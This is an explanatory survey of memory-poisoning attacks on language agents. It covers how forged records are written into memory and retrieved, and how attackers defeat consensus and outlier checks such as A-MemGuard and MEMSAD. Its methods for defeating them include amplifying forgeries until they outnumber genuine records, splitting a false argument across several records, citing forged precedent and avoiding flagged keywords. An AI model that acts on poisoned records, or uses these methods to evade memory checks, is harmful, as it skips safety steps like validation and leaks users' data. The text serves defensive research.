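# Memory poisoning of language agents through mutually corroborating false records

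## How agent memory works and how false records enter it

Memory poisoning is an attack on language agents, programs in which a large language model plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a database client or a web browser. Many agents have persistent memory, which they write to in one session and read from in later ones. An attacker who gets false or malicious records into that memory can steer what the agent does long afterwards. One false record may be enough, but an attacker can also plant several that support one another so that none stands out.

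### The life of one record

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to load files of patient data into its database. The hospital requires the agent to validate each file (check the columns, date formats and patient numbers) before importing it. On Monday a clerk asks the agent to import the admissions file from a partner clinic. The agent validates the file, sets aside a few rows with impossible birth dates and imports the rest.

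The agent's design determines what it then keeps. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) lists four usual forms: a summary, a set of extracted facts, a useful trajectory (the sequence of steps that worked) and verbatim text. Here the record might contain the clerk's request, the steps taken and a note that the import succeeded.

On Friday another clerk asks for an import of the discharge file. The model itself has kept nothing from Monday, so the memory system has to find the old record. It does this with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts close in meaning lie close together, and the usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists:

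cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let Friday's request be (0.8, 0.6), Monday's record (0.6, 0.8) and an unrelated record about the canteen menu (−0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1, so each record's cosine with Friday's request is the sum of the products: 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 for Monday's record and −0.48 + 0.48 = 0 for the menu. In top-k retrieval, the system ranks every stored record this way and takes the k highest. The number k is small; the agents in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) retrieve three, four or five records.

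The system adds those records to the model's context as worked examples, along with the new request, and the model tends to imitate them. Monday's record contains a validation step, so Friday's run probably will too. If Friday's import succeeds, the system stores it as a new record.

The score measures how closely a stored text resembles the new request, not whether the text is true, so a forged record of a past import can score as high as a genuine one. Most systems also keep no reliable information on where a record came from (its provenance), so they present forged and genuine records to the model in the same way.

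Not every agent follows this pattern exactly. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studies two agents that differ at the retrieval step, and the difference matters a good deal to an attacker. HERMES loads its persistent memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw searches memory only when the model calls a search tool.

### Facts, examples and decision logs

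The hospital's agent could hold three kinds of record about validation, and a forgery of each would work differently.

A stored fact is a claim about the world or the user, such as "files from the partner clinic arrive already validated", which someone could in principle check by calling the clinic. A stored example is a record of a past task with its steps and outcome, and the model imitates those steps even if no one has stated a rule. Some agents also turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, often called a skill, and follow it step by step.

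A decision log records the agent's own reasoning, such as "skipped validation because the clinic had already run it". The preprint *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) introduced FARMA, an attack on this kind of memory. Its companion defence recognises four types of stored reasoning: decision logs, thought chains, reflections and rationales. A forged log is hard to refute because it concerns what the agent did and why. Checking it requires a separate record of the agent's past actions, which many systems do not keep.

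### Prompt injection and poisoned training data

In prompt injection, the better-known attack, the attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document, and the model follows them while that text is in its context. The effect normally ends with the session. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email with a false instruction to forward outgoing invoices to an outside address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory might store the instruction as a user preference and apply it to every later invoice, even after the email has left its context.

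Prompt injection and memory poisoning overlap, since injected text often causes the false record, but defences against prompt injection work poorly against memory poisoning. Dash and colleagues tried four prompt-injection detectors on memory-poisoning inputs. The best, PromptArmor, flagged 67.67% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1.00%. It caught 84.44% of the inputs that contained explicit commands or similar markers, but only 42.50% of those that read like ordinary facts or past successes. Adapting it to memory poisoning did not help. This is roughly what one would expect, because a statement such as "the clinic validates its own files" contains no suspicious instruction for a detector to find.

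A poisoned record acts only as an example or context when the agent retrieves it, so memory poisoning leaves the model's weights unchanged, unlike poisoning of training data. The attacker therefore needs no access to training. The operator can undo the damage by deleting the record, but first has to find it and any later records that the agent derived from it.

### Four ways a record gets written

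Dash and colleagues describe four channels through which an agent writes to long-term memory. A cover note that arrives with the clinic's file could use two of these. One is explicit instruction, where the note contains an instruction to remember that validation is unnecessary and the agent follows it. The other is a standing policy, included in many system prompts, to save anything "relevant" or "important". Under this policy, the agent may still save a note that merely states that the clinic validates its own files. The model judges what to store, so the attacker only has to write something that seems useful.

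The third channel is compaction, in which the agent condenses a conversation into memory when the conversation exceeds its limit or the session ends. The agent treats repetition as a sign of importance, so an attacker can state the same false claim in several wordings and expect it to survive. The attacker can also pad the input to trigger compaction. In the fourth channel, the agent completes a task and saves the steps as a skill. If the agent skipped validation and no error occurred, the saved skill also skips validation, and each further run without an error counts in the skill's favour.

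The group built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases, to measure these channels and presented it at an ICML 2026 workshop. Attack success rate usually means the share of trials in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, but in MPBench it means the share of cases in which the malicious instruction reached memory. A separate figure gives the share of those successful writes that influenced a later session.

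The average write rate was 34.25% on OpenClaw and 66.67% on HERMES, and the rate of later influence was 17.40% on OpenClaw and 64.70% on HERMES. Forged records of past successes are the type closest to the hospital example, and multiplying the write and influence rates for that type gives a combined rate of about 4% on OpenClaw and 26% on HERMES. The difference is consistent with how the agents are designed, since HERMES writes to memory more freely and loads what it has written into every session. The exact rates may not apply to other setups, because both agents ran on a single model, GPT-OSS-120B, and in some domains the benchmark supplied the malicious text as a labelled block instead of letting the agent fetch it.

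### Where the attacker stands

An attack is only as realistic as the access it assumes, and the early attacks assumed quite different things.

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who can write directly to part of the store. The method searches for a trigger, a short phrase that moves any request containing it into a region of the embedding space away from normal requests. The forged records contain the same phrase, so they lie in the same region and are retrieved for those requests. The agent handles requests without the phrase normally. The abstract reports an average attack success rate above 80% across three agents, with forged records making up less than 0.1% of the store. The introduction gives success rates of 82% for retrieval and 63% end to end, and the end-to-end figure is the better guide to the agent's behaviour. The attack also requires someone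 to get the trigger into the victim's request.

An attacker who controls a tool has less power than one who controls the memory store, but still has a lot. FARMA assumes this kind of attacker, and the preprint *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) adopts the same threat model to test a defence. The attacker controls a plugin with permission to write to memory and can use it repeatedly, but cannot change the agent's code or system prompt. The goal is to make the agent skip a required safety step such as validation. Because the plugin is authorised to write, checking who wrote a record does not reveal the attack.

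MINJA, an attack by Dong and colleagues, needs only ordinary queries, provided that all users share one memory store. To have questions about patient A answered with patient B's data, for example, the attacker asks a harmless question about A and appends a claim that A's data is now saved under B. The agent repeats the claim in its reasoning and fetches B's data, and the system stores the exchange. The attacker then asks again several times, shortening the claim each time until it is gone, while the stored records serve as examples that lead the agent to repeat the false reasoning. The store then holds ordinary questions about A paired with corrupted reasoning, and a genuine question about A will retrieve these records.

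Dong and colleagues published the attack at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. Across three types of agent running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, 98.2% of the attack queries produced the malicious reasoning and so created a malicious record. On average, the answers to 76.8% of victims' test queries contained the attacker's reasoning steps. This attack success rate ranged from 57.0% on one medical dataset to 98.9% on a shopping task.

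In the last position, the attacker is an outsider who can only put text where the agent will read it. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) used a documentation file containing a block of code. When the agent runs the code, it builds a memory store of 100 sound examples and 10 forged ones. In one forged record, the answer to a question about validating a table quickly is to skip the strict checks and then mark validation as passed. Its tags include "validated" and "safe". Across 12 test requests, 23 of the 48 retrieved records (47.9%) were forged, although forged records made up only about 9% of the store. This preprint measured only retrieval, so it does not establish how often the agent would have followed the bad advice. The attack also depends on an agent that runs code it finds in documents.

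Later attacks don't require direct access to the store or the agent, which Torres and colleagues consider an impractical assumption. Their attack, GhostWriter, uses emails, such as one stating that a colleague's address has changed. In tests on five agents and four models, about 98% of the payloads reached memory, and the average activation rate was about 60%. *Hidden in Memory*, an abstract on the ICML website, covers documents, web pages and code repositories that plant false memories about the user. Newer models are evidently still vulnerable, since the assistants stored these memories in up to 99.8% of attempts on GPT-5.5. Once stored, the memories led to the attacker's intended actions in 60–89% of evaluations.

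### How far the rates depend on an empty memory

Many of the high figures come from agents with little or no history. MINJA's medical agent started with four genuine records, and its shopping and question-answering agents started with none. Genuine users added 30 to 50 queries during the attack, but none concerned the victim term.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested how relevant records already in memory affect an attack. They ran MINJA against a medical-records agent, first with an empty memory and then with six genuine records, two of them about the victim patient. The attack success rate fell from 62% to 6.67% on GPT-4o-mini and from 52.94% to 0% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It rose again when the agent retrieved more records. With ten in context and twice as many attack queries, it reached 38% and 27.27%, respectively.

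The drop is large, but the preprint does not show that MINJA fails in general. It used one pair of patients and, in the main comparison, two attack queries, whereas Dong and colleagues used fifteen on their medical agent. It also ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. Containing a second patient number lowers a malicious record's rank under that measure, but might barely change its embedding. Dong and colleagues had seen a milder version of the effect. As the number of genuine queries rose from 25 to 100, MINJA's success on one medical dataset fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but it stayed above 80% on another medical dataset and the shopping task.

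The broadest evidence on this point comes from MemoryDojo, a preprint benchmark of 155 multi-session task sequences. The attacker appends malicious text to a single tool result, and the agent then continues with ordinary tasks. Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems with GPT-5.6-Luna and counted a run as affected if the agent carried out the attacker's goal in at least one later session. With plain payloads and tasks from one domain, 14.52% to 45.70% of runs were affected, depending on the memory system. Payloads tuned to each system raised the range to 30.11% to 70.97%.

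They then filled memory with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation before mixed-domain tasks began. In all five systems, the agents both retrieved the malicious content and acted on it less often than in the same tasks without that history. In Letta, the attack no longer affected later behaviour. In Memora, the agent pursued the attacker's goal in only 5.32% of later tasks, but 45.16% of runs contained at least one such task, which could be enough for an attacker who needs a single bad import.

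A memory that already holds genuine records seems to weaken the attack, probably because those records compete with the false ones for the k places in the context. The total number of genuine records probably matters less than the number that resemble the victim's request.

### Real products and real attackers

Researchers have demonstrated memory poisoning on commercial products several times. In SpAIware, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger disclosed in 2024, instructions planted in ChatGPT's memory caused its Mac app to send later conversations to an outside server. Dash and colleagues cite further incidents involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, and TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports demonstrations on Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

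Idan Habler, a security researcher at Cisco, described a more recent case, MemoryTrap, in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*. MemoryTrap was a method for compromising the memory of the coding agent Claude Code, and it has since been remedied. A single poisoned memory object could spread across sessions, users and subagents (helper agents that handle part of a task for the main agent). OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, now includes memory and context poisoning among its top risks for agentic applications.

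According to IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?*, the security company Forcepoint lists web pages, shared documents, support tickets, email footers, chat messages and PDFs with hidden text as possible entry points for false records.

Criminal use looks limited so far. O'Flaherty (2026) reported on 3 November in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that attackers had not yet adopted the technique broadly and that most demonstrations came from researchers. Two reports cited by Yang and colleagues suggest some use outside the laboratory. Microsoft reported in February 2026 on the manipulation of AI memory for profit, and the security company Socket reported in May 2026 on a cryptocurrency stealer spread through software packages. These isolated cases are compatible with O'Flaherty's account, but they make it unsafe to treat memory poisoning as purely a research exercise.

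## What outlier detection assumes about false records

A defender often cannot tell from a record's text whether the record is true, but can still compare it with other records. Outlier detection flags a record that differs from most of those it is compared with. Suppose the hospital's agent retrieves four past imports for a new request, and three include validation while one skips it. The detector can flag the one that skips it without anyone calling the clinic.

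Some detectors compare the wording or embeddings of records. A consensus check compares what the records imply for the current task and treats those that disagree with the majority as suspect, so it can catch a record with ordinary wording but unusual advice.

### The argument and its premises

The case for outlier detection rests on five premises:

1. Most of the records in the comparison are genuine.
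2. Genuine records agree with one another on whatever the detector measures.
3. A harmful record must differ from them on that measure.
4. Forged records do not form a group of their own.
5. The attacker cannot shape the set of records that the detector compares.

If all five premises hold, the outliers are the harmful records, and the system can drop them without knowing which records are true. This is useful because verifying records usually takes a lot of work. But the detector measures only agreement, which is evidence of truth only if the premises hold.

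### A worked example with the median

Suppose a detector scores each record from 0 to 1 by how strongly it supports validating a file before import. The detector takes the median score and then the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from that median:

MAD = median(|xᵢ − median(x)|)

It flags any record more than 3 MADs from the median.

Five genuine records score 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98, and one forgery scores 0.10. The median of the six is 0.93. The distances from it are 0.01, 0.01, 0.03, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.83, so their median, the MAD, is 0.03. The forgery lies 0.83 / 0.03, or about 28 MADs, from the median, while the furthest genuine record lies less than 2 MADs away, so the detector flags only the forgery.

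If seven forgeries replace that one, with scores from 0.08 to 0.14 in steps of 0.01, the median of the twelve scores is 0.135, which is inside the forged group, and the MAD is 0.05. The furthest forgery is 1.1 MADs from the median, while every genuine record is at least 15 MADs away. The detector removes all five genuine records and keeps all seven forgeries, although no forgery has become more plausible.

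The cases in between are also instructive:

| Forgeries (scores) | Median | MAD | Forgeries: MADs from median | Genuine records: MADs from median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.10) | 0.93 | 0.03 | 27.7 | 0.3–1.7 |
| 4 (0.08–0.11) | 0.90 | 0.08 | 9.9–10.3 | 0–1.0 |
| 5 (0.08–0.12) | 0.51 | 0.415 | 0.9–1.0 | 0.9–1.1 |
| 7 (0.08–0.14) | 0.135 | 0.05 | 0.1–1.1 | 15.3–16.9 |

With four forgeries, the detector still catches them all, though by a smaller margin. With five, the median falls in the gap between the two groups, the MAD becomes very large and the detector flags nothing. Statisticians call this masking, which happens when outliers distort the centre or the spread so much that the rule misses them. With seven, the detector also flags good records. This is called swamping, and it is worse for the hospital because the agent loses the records from which it would have learned to validate the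 file.

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of bad data that can move it as far as an attacker likes. For the mean, a single extreme value is enough. A rule that flagged anything more than 3 standard deviations from the mean would miss even the lone forgery in the first case. That forgery pulls the mean down to 0.80 and raises the standard deviation to 0.34, so it lies only about 2 standard deviations out. No point in a sample of six can lie more than 2.04 standard deviations from the mean.

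The median and the MAD have a breakdown point of about one half. No method that uses only the scores and treats all records alike can do better, because it can't distinguish seven forgeries near 0.1 and five genuine records near 0.9 from seven genuine records near 0.1 and five forgeries near 0.9. The breakdown point is a fraction of the records being compared, whatever the size of the store, so an agent that compares four retrieved records reaches it with two forgeries.

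### Which premises mutual corroboration breaks

Mutually corroborating forgeries violate the assumption that forgeries do not form a group. A density-based detector treats a record as normal if it has enough close neighbours, so a handful of matching forgeries might pass even among thousands of genuine records. A median-based detector is less vulnerable, and catches the four matching forgeries in the table because they are still a minority.

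The premise that most of the compared records are true fails only if enough forgeries enter the comparison. The attacker can simply add many forgeries, and *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* reports that FARMA defeats a consensus check this way. The attacker can also write forgeries that resemble the victim's request, so that the agent retrieves them together. This works because the premise about the comparison set is false for most agents. Anyone who can get text into memory can add candidates, and the similarity ranking places those written to match the request higher.

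The assumption that a harmful record must differ from genuine ones is more reliable. A false record that recommends skipping validation can only do harm if it conflicts with records that include validation. But the conflict shows only that there are two groups of records, and the detector needs other information to identify the false group.

An attacker may even avoid the conflict by splitting a false argument across several records. The attacker could write in one record that the clinic validates its own files, and in another that the hospital accepts validation done elsewhere. Neither record contains a recommendation to skip the check, and each is compatible with a log of a past import that included the check, but together they support skipping it.

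Genuine records often agree only weakly, because procedures change and two correct records may concern different parts of a question. An attacker therefore needs fewer forgeries. Suppose a system compares eight records and follows the largest group. In two genuine records the agent validates every column, in two it validates only dates and patient numbers, and in one it sends the file to a supervisor. The other three records are identical forgeries, and they form the largest group with 37.5% of the records.

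### How A-MemGuard compares records

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025 preprint, accepted at ICML 2026) presents a consensus check for agent memory that several later studies use as a baseline. Its threat model explicitly assumes that most records in memory are benign and only a small fraction are malicious.

A-MemGuard runs after the agent retrieves records and before it acts. For each record separately, the model writes out what the record implies for the current request and condenses the result into a reasoning path, a chain of entities and relations. A genuine record might give "discharge file → validate → import", and a forged one "discharge file → skip validation → import".

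A second call to a language model then acts as a judge. According to Wei and colleagues, the judge drafts a consensus plan from all the paths and decides whether each path is consistent with that plan. The system removes the records behind the inconsistent paths before the agent plans its action. Their published prompt also has the judge check whether each path fits the original request and is safe enough, so the check is not purely a vote.

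Finally, the system saves each rejected path in a separate store of lessons. After the agent drafts a plan, the system searches this store for similar paths. If it finds any, it shows them to the agent under a critical warning and has the agent revise the plan. This is meant to stop one bad decision from becoming a precedent for the next. But if forged records set the consensus, the system would save the genuine path as a mistake and later warn the agent against validating files.

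The design can also miss a harmful conclusion that follows only from two records together, because each path comes from one record and the conclusion might not appear in any of them. The check needs more than one record to make a comparison. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on memory formation, adapted A-MemGuard to its own architecture, and this version skips validation when the input is a single record.

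### The original results

Wei and colleagues tested the defence against AgentPoison, the trigger-based attack, on a medical-records agent and a question-answering agent. They used GPT-4o-mini and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, each with two retrieval methods, and the agents retrieved four records at a time. They measured attack success at retrieval, in the agent's reasoning and in the completed task.

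A-MemGuard reduced the attack's success at retrieval on the medical-records agent from 100% to between 0% and 2.13%, which fits the abstract's claim of a cut of over 95%. Attack success on the completed task, a better guide to harm, fell from 100% to between 6.38% and 36.17%. On the question-answering agent it fell much less, by 11% to 36% of its original level, and in one setup it was still 42.85% with the defence on.

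Against MINJA, an attack that works through ordinary queries, the defense lowered the average success rate over nine victim terms from 66.7% to 25.6% on GPT-4o-mini and from 63.3% to 23.3% on the Llama model. The drop varied a lot between terms. For "patient", GPT-4o-mini's rate fell only from 80% to 70%.

Other detectors did worse. One filter used the median and the MAD, as in the worked example, but applied them to perplexity (how surprising a text is to a language model). On the medical-records agent, the attack's success at retrieval stayed at 100%, probably because the forged records did not differ enough in perplexity from genuine ones.

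The team also tried ways of comparing reasoning paths that need less computation. When they measured each path's distance from the average embedding, attacks succeeded 100% of the time at retrieval for every threshold, and between 72.3% and 100% of the time on the completed task. DBSCAN, a density-based method, blocked every forged record at retrieval under one strict setting, but accuracy on ordinary tasks dropped to 38.3%. A looser setting gave 63.8% accuracy but let 97.9% of attacks succeed.

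Retrieving more records made A-MemGuard stronger. With the Llama model on medical records, the attack's success rate on the completed task fell from 42.13% with two records to 36.17% with four and 4.25% with eight. This seems to contradict Sunil and colleagues, who found that the MINJA attack recovered as the agent retrieved more records. The results are compatible if the extra records differed in kind, because more records help a consensus check when they are genuine and could hurt it when they are forged.

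Wei and colleagues also offer direct evidence that harmful records differ from harmless ones. They extracted relations between entities from labelled agent interactions in 17 scenarios and found that less than 1% of the relations occurred in both harmless and malicious interactions. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the relations contain specific names and objects, so two sets of harmless interactions might also share very few. The comparison includes no baseline for the overlap between harmless interactions.

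### Two later tests

In *MAFIA*, a preprint on a query-only attack, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the official A-MemGuard checker with GPT-5.4-mini. They used nine pairs of patients, in which the attacker wants the agent to answer questions about one patient using the other's data. For each pair, the memory held 5,842 benign records and 90 forged ones, and the agent retrieved the top four records for each of 103 questions.

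Depending on the pair, the checker flagged 72.2% to 80.8% of the forged records that the agent retrieved and 41.0% to 48.4% of the benign ones. In these figures, a record counts once for each question for which the agent retrieved it. With MINJA's forgeries in place of MAFIA's, the checker flagged an average of 67.9% of the forged records and 43.4% of the benign ones.

The loss of benign records may be a case of swamping, or the checker may reject many genuine records whatever else the agent retrieves. Chen and colleagues report no run with a clean memory, so the test cannot show which explanation is right.

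The results also show that the checker does more than follow the majority of records. For one pair, an average of 2.63 of the four retrieved records were forged, yet the checker flagged 80.8% of the forged appearances. A median-based rule would usually have failed with that many forgeries. The checker also compares each path with the request, and a path that switches patients conflicts with a request about a named patient. Even so, the published rates for that pair imply that filtering would leave an average of about 0.5 forged and 0.8 genuine records per question, so roughly 40% of the records the agent still saw were forged. The test did not measure what the agent then did.

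In *SAFE-Mem*, also a preprint, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) used A-MemGuard as a baseline for their own defence, which limits how the agent may use a claim depending on its source. They wrote all the cases of MPBench, the benchmark by Dash and colleagues, into one memory and retrieved the four facts most similar to each request. They counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o-mini judged that the agent's answer endorsed or acted on the injected memory.

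Some MPBench attacks repeat their message in several paraphrased copies. The table gives attack success for these cases, with and without A-MemGuard, on the older GPT-4o-mini and the newer GPT-5.6-terra:

| Copies | Cases | GPT-4o-mini, no defence | GPT-4o-mini, A-MemGuard | GPT-5.6-terra, no defence | GPT-5.6-terra, A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 344 | 45.1% | 36.0% | 28.2% | 17.7% |
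| 4 | 18 | 38.9% | 16.7% | 22.2% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 226 | 76.5% | 68.1% | 36.7% | 14.2% |

On GPT-4o-mini, attacks against A-MemGuard succeeded 36.0% of the time with three copies and 68.1% with five. Li and colleagues attribute the rise to the copies becoming the consensus. That may partly explain it, but success without any defence rose almost as much, from 45.1% to 76.5%. A-MemGuard lowered success by about 9 percentage points with three copies and 8 with five, so it was not very effective in either case, and the extra copies barely changed the reduction.

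The comparison also uses different attacks for the three-copy and five-copy cases, so the five-copy attacks may be stronger for other reasons. Three copies could already form a majority of four retrieved facts, so a simple majority effect should have appeared in both groups. On GPT-5.6-terra the trend reverses, and success against A-MemGuard falls from 17.7% to 14.2%. A stronger model may be better at noticing that a path is unsafe or does not fit the request, even when several paths agree. A cleaner test would vary only the number of copies in the same attack.

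The evidence that consensus checks discard genuine records is more consistent. On a medical-records agent under MINJA, Li and colleagues found that A-MemGuard removed 39.3% of the memories retrieved for benign questions, close to the rate in the MAFIA test. They also tested it on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. With A-MemGuard, accuracy fell from 50.2% to 38.1% on GPT-5.6-terra and from 50.4% to 19.7% on Claude Haiku 5.5, but barely changed on GPT-4o-mini. Swamping by an attacker cannot explain these losses, because the test included no attack or forged records. A likely cause is that the answer to such a question is often in a single record, which differs from the others retrieved with it.

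The premise that genuine records agree may be reasonable for an agent that repeats one procedure, such as importing files, but it is a bad description of a memory full of separate facts.

### MEMSAD's check at writing time

The preprint *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) proposed a check that runs before the system stores a record. The check compares the new record with recent queries instead of with other records. Gowda reasons that a forged record has to lie close to the victim's queries for the agent to retrieve it, and that a detector can measure this closeness.

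The system keeps a history H of recent queries. For a new record c, the basic score is its highest cosine similarity to any query in that history:

s(c) = max over q in H of cos(E(c), E(q))

Here E turns a text into its embedding. The system computes the same score for a reference set of benign records, takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ, and rejects the new record if

s(c) > μ + κσ

where κ sets how strict the check is. The version that Gowda deploys averages the highest similarity with the mean similarity over the whole history, so that it can also catch a record that is moderately close to many queries.

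The check scores each record separately, so the scores do not change when seven forgeries outnumber five genuine records. It therefore does not assume that most records are genuine, or anything about groups of forged records. It still needs a clean reference set, because the mean and standard deviation have the low breakdown point described earlier. It also assumes that forged records lie closer to queries than genuine ones. If the genuine records lie further away, several forgeries could each score just below the threshold and still fill the context together.

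Gowda proves that, under the basic score, an attacker faces a trade-off between evading detection and getting the false record retrieved. Both depend on similarity to a query, so any small continuous change to the record's embedding that lowers its detection score also lowers its similarity to the closest past query. For the deployed score, only a weaker version of this result holds, and it requires an additional assumption.

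The guarantee of detection is narrower. Let s_adv be the forged record's similarity to the victim's query, and s̄ the highest similarity that any benign reference record has to the same query. MEMSAD is certain to detect the forgery if

s_adv − s̄ > κσ + η

where η bounds the error in setting the threshold. The forgery must therefore be closer to the query than the best benign reference record by a clear margin. But it can enter the top k without beating every benign record, and in that case the guarantee does not apply.

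This can be restrictive, as in the hospital example, where Monday's genuine record had a cosine of 0.96 with Friday's request. No cosine can exceed 1, so with that record in the reference set a forgery could lead by at most 0.04, and the guarantee would cover no forgery unless κσ + η were smaller than 0.04. Agents that store past requests will often face this limit, because their genuine records resemble new requests of the same kind.

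Text also does not change continuously, so when an attacker replaces words with synonyms, the embedding moves in jumps that the proof does not cover. According to the abstract, combinations of defences detected all the poisoned entries from three attacks with no false alarms, but synonym substitution evaded detection with almost no loss of retrieval success. Adding a comparison of character sequences closed only part of this gap.

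Finally, the guarantee assumes that the victim's query is typical of the recorded history. Gowda notes that the guarantee no longer holds if a colluding user fills the history with crafted queries. The history has a fixed capacity and drops its oldest entries first, so such a user could push out the genuine queries that would have exposed a forgery. An attacker using MINJA already submits queries to a memory that all users share, and might need no further access to do this.

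## How forged records are made to support one another

An attacker who can plant several forged records has to decide how they will relate to one another. This choice affects how many of them the agent must retrieve for the attack to work and which checks are likely to catch them.

### Four forms of support

Suppose again that the attacker wants the hospital's agent to import the partner clinic's files without validating them. The simplest method is to store the same false statement several times. Identical texts have identical embeddings, so every copy gets the same similarity score. If one copy ranks above the best genuine record, they all do, and an agent that retrieves four records will retrieve four copies and no genuine records.

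Identical copies are also the easiest to remove, since a program can find them by comparing strings. But removing the duplicates still leaves one copy of the claim in memory. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested Mem0, a memory system that merges new facts with stored ones. Merging absorbed 67% of the entries admitted with a Gemma model and 86% with a Llama model, mostly by combining false claims with false beliefs already in the store. The share of test configurations that held a false belief barely changed, at 62% with and without Mem0 on Gemma, and 60% versus 63% on Llama.

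Uniform wording can even help the attacker against defences that run the agent several times and take a majority vote over its answers. If the vote compares exact strings, two identical forged answers beat three honest answers that are worded differently. *SMSR* (2026) calls this the consistent minority effect. In one run of 15 scenarios, the attack succeeded 93.3% of the time when the vote compared strings and 13.3% when it compared verdicts.

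The attacker can get past a duplicate check by paraphrasing the claim. In Li and colleagues' threat model for SAFE-Mem, the attacker spreads paraphrases of one message across many web pages, emails or documents long before the targeted session. Each paraphrase has a slightly different embedding, so together they can match a wider range of requests than identical copies can. Rewording does little to weaken the paraphrases' apparent agreement. A-MemGuard, the consensus check that compares what each record implies, would probably reduce them all to the same reasoning path.

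An attacker can also forge records that cite earlier forged ones as precedent. The first log might describe an import that went ahead without validation because the clinic had already checked the file. The second describes a similar import and cites the first as justification, and a third cites both. Together, the logs appear to document a practice that has worked repeatedly, whereas paraphrases only repeat a claim. A system that looked up the cited logs would find them, although the imports they describe never took place.

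A citation can help even a single false record get past a defense. In the shared-memory study, A-MemGuard's consistency check accepted false claims when the cited sources supported them. It rejected between 0% and 18% of false candidates, depending on the model family.

The last form of support is the split argument, such as the earlier pair of records about the clinic validating its own files and the hospital accepting outside validation. Neither record contains the harmful conclusion, so a reviewer who reads them one at a time might approve both. The attack works only if the agent retrieves them together and draws the conclusion itself.

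### Measuring whether records repeat or complete one another

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure this difference. The preprint's benchmark has 1,227 cases, and in one group the attacker divides a false claim among several plausible records. One example introduces an attacker's server address through three remarks: that there are two deployment environments, that the new one responds faster, and what its address is. The example is imperfect because the last remark contains the attacker's address and might look suspicious by itself.

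To see how retrieved records interact, Gao and colleagues remove some of them and measure how much the model's response changes. Let Δᵢ be the change after removing record i, Δⱼ the change after removing record j, and Δᵢⱼ the change after removing both. The interaction is

Ωᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − Δᵢⱼ

Suppose the change is 1 if the response goes from harmful to safe and 0 if it stays harmful. If the harm requires two fragments, removing either one prevents it, so Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the records are copies and either is enough to cause the harm, removing one has no effect but removing both does, so Ω = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. If only one record matters, Ω = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. A positive Ω therefore indicates that the records complete one another, and a negative Ω indicates that they duplicate one another.

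In the benchmark's multi-record cases, the average interaction was 0.176, measured on a continuous scale rather than the 0-or-1 scale used here. Removing all the fragments made 88.9% of the harmful responses safe. Both results are consistent with an attack in which the records complete one another.

Copies and fragments fail in different ways. An attacker who plants ten copies can lose several without much harm to the attack, whereas losing one necessary fragment breaks it. The benchmark shows both the benefit and the cost of using fragments. The table gives the share of cases in which the model's response matched the attacker's target, with and without three of the defences tested:

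| Defence | One harmful record | Several fragments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% |
| Consistency check on new records | 4.8% | 22.5% |
| Filter for unusually novel records | 41.1% | 20.4% |
| Ranking by source reliability | 43.7% | 17.0% |

The consistency check worked much better against single harmful records than against fragments, as one would expect if fragments look harmless when the system stores them. The other two defences worked better against fragments, probably because they often removed or demoted at least one, which was enough to break the argument. Incomplete retrieval was a common obstacle for the attacker even with write-time defences in place. In 38.6% of the multi-record cases, the fragments reached memory but the agent did not retrieve all of them.

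Checks on single records can stop a distributed attack by catching just one necessary fragment, so the common claim that they cannot handle such attacks is too strong. They do miss more of these attacks when they look for openly harmful content. A careful attacker could respond by planting several paraphrases of each fragment, but that would leave more records for the system to detect.

### How FARMA builds a false precedent

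FARMA (the Forged Amplifying Rationale Memory Attack) is the most fully developed use of forged precedent. Karamchandani and colleagues introduced this two-phase attack on decision logs in July 2026 in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*.

In the first phase, the attacker plants three forged decision logs, called seeds. They imitate the format of the agent's own logs and concern the exact task the attacker wants to influence. Each records that the agent has already completed a required safety check, so repeating it would seem unnecessary. The attacker avoids words such as "skip" and "bypass", which a keyword filter would catch.

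In the second phase, amplification, the attacker spends ten cycles adding entries that describe the same practice and cite the number of earlier runs that agree with it. This number grows as the forgeries accumulate. If each cycle adds one entry, for example, the first can cite three earlier runs and the last can cite 12, bringing the total to 13 forgeries. The cited entries do exist in memory, but the whole series depends on the three invented seeds.

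Amplification, which means adding more forgeries on the same subject, has three intended effects. It gives the agent more chances to retrieve a forgery. It can also make the forgeries outnumber the genuine records, so that a consensus check treats the false practice as normal. Finally, it gives the model an apparent precedent, because the practice looks safer when the records show it working a dozen times instead of once.

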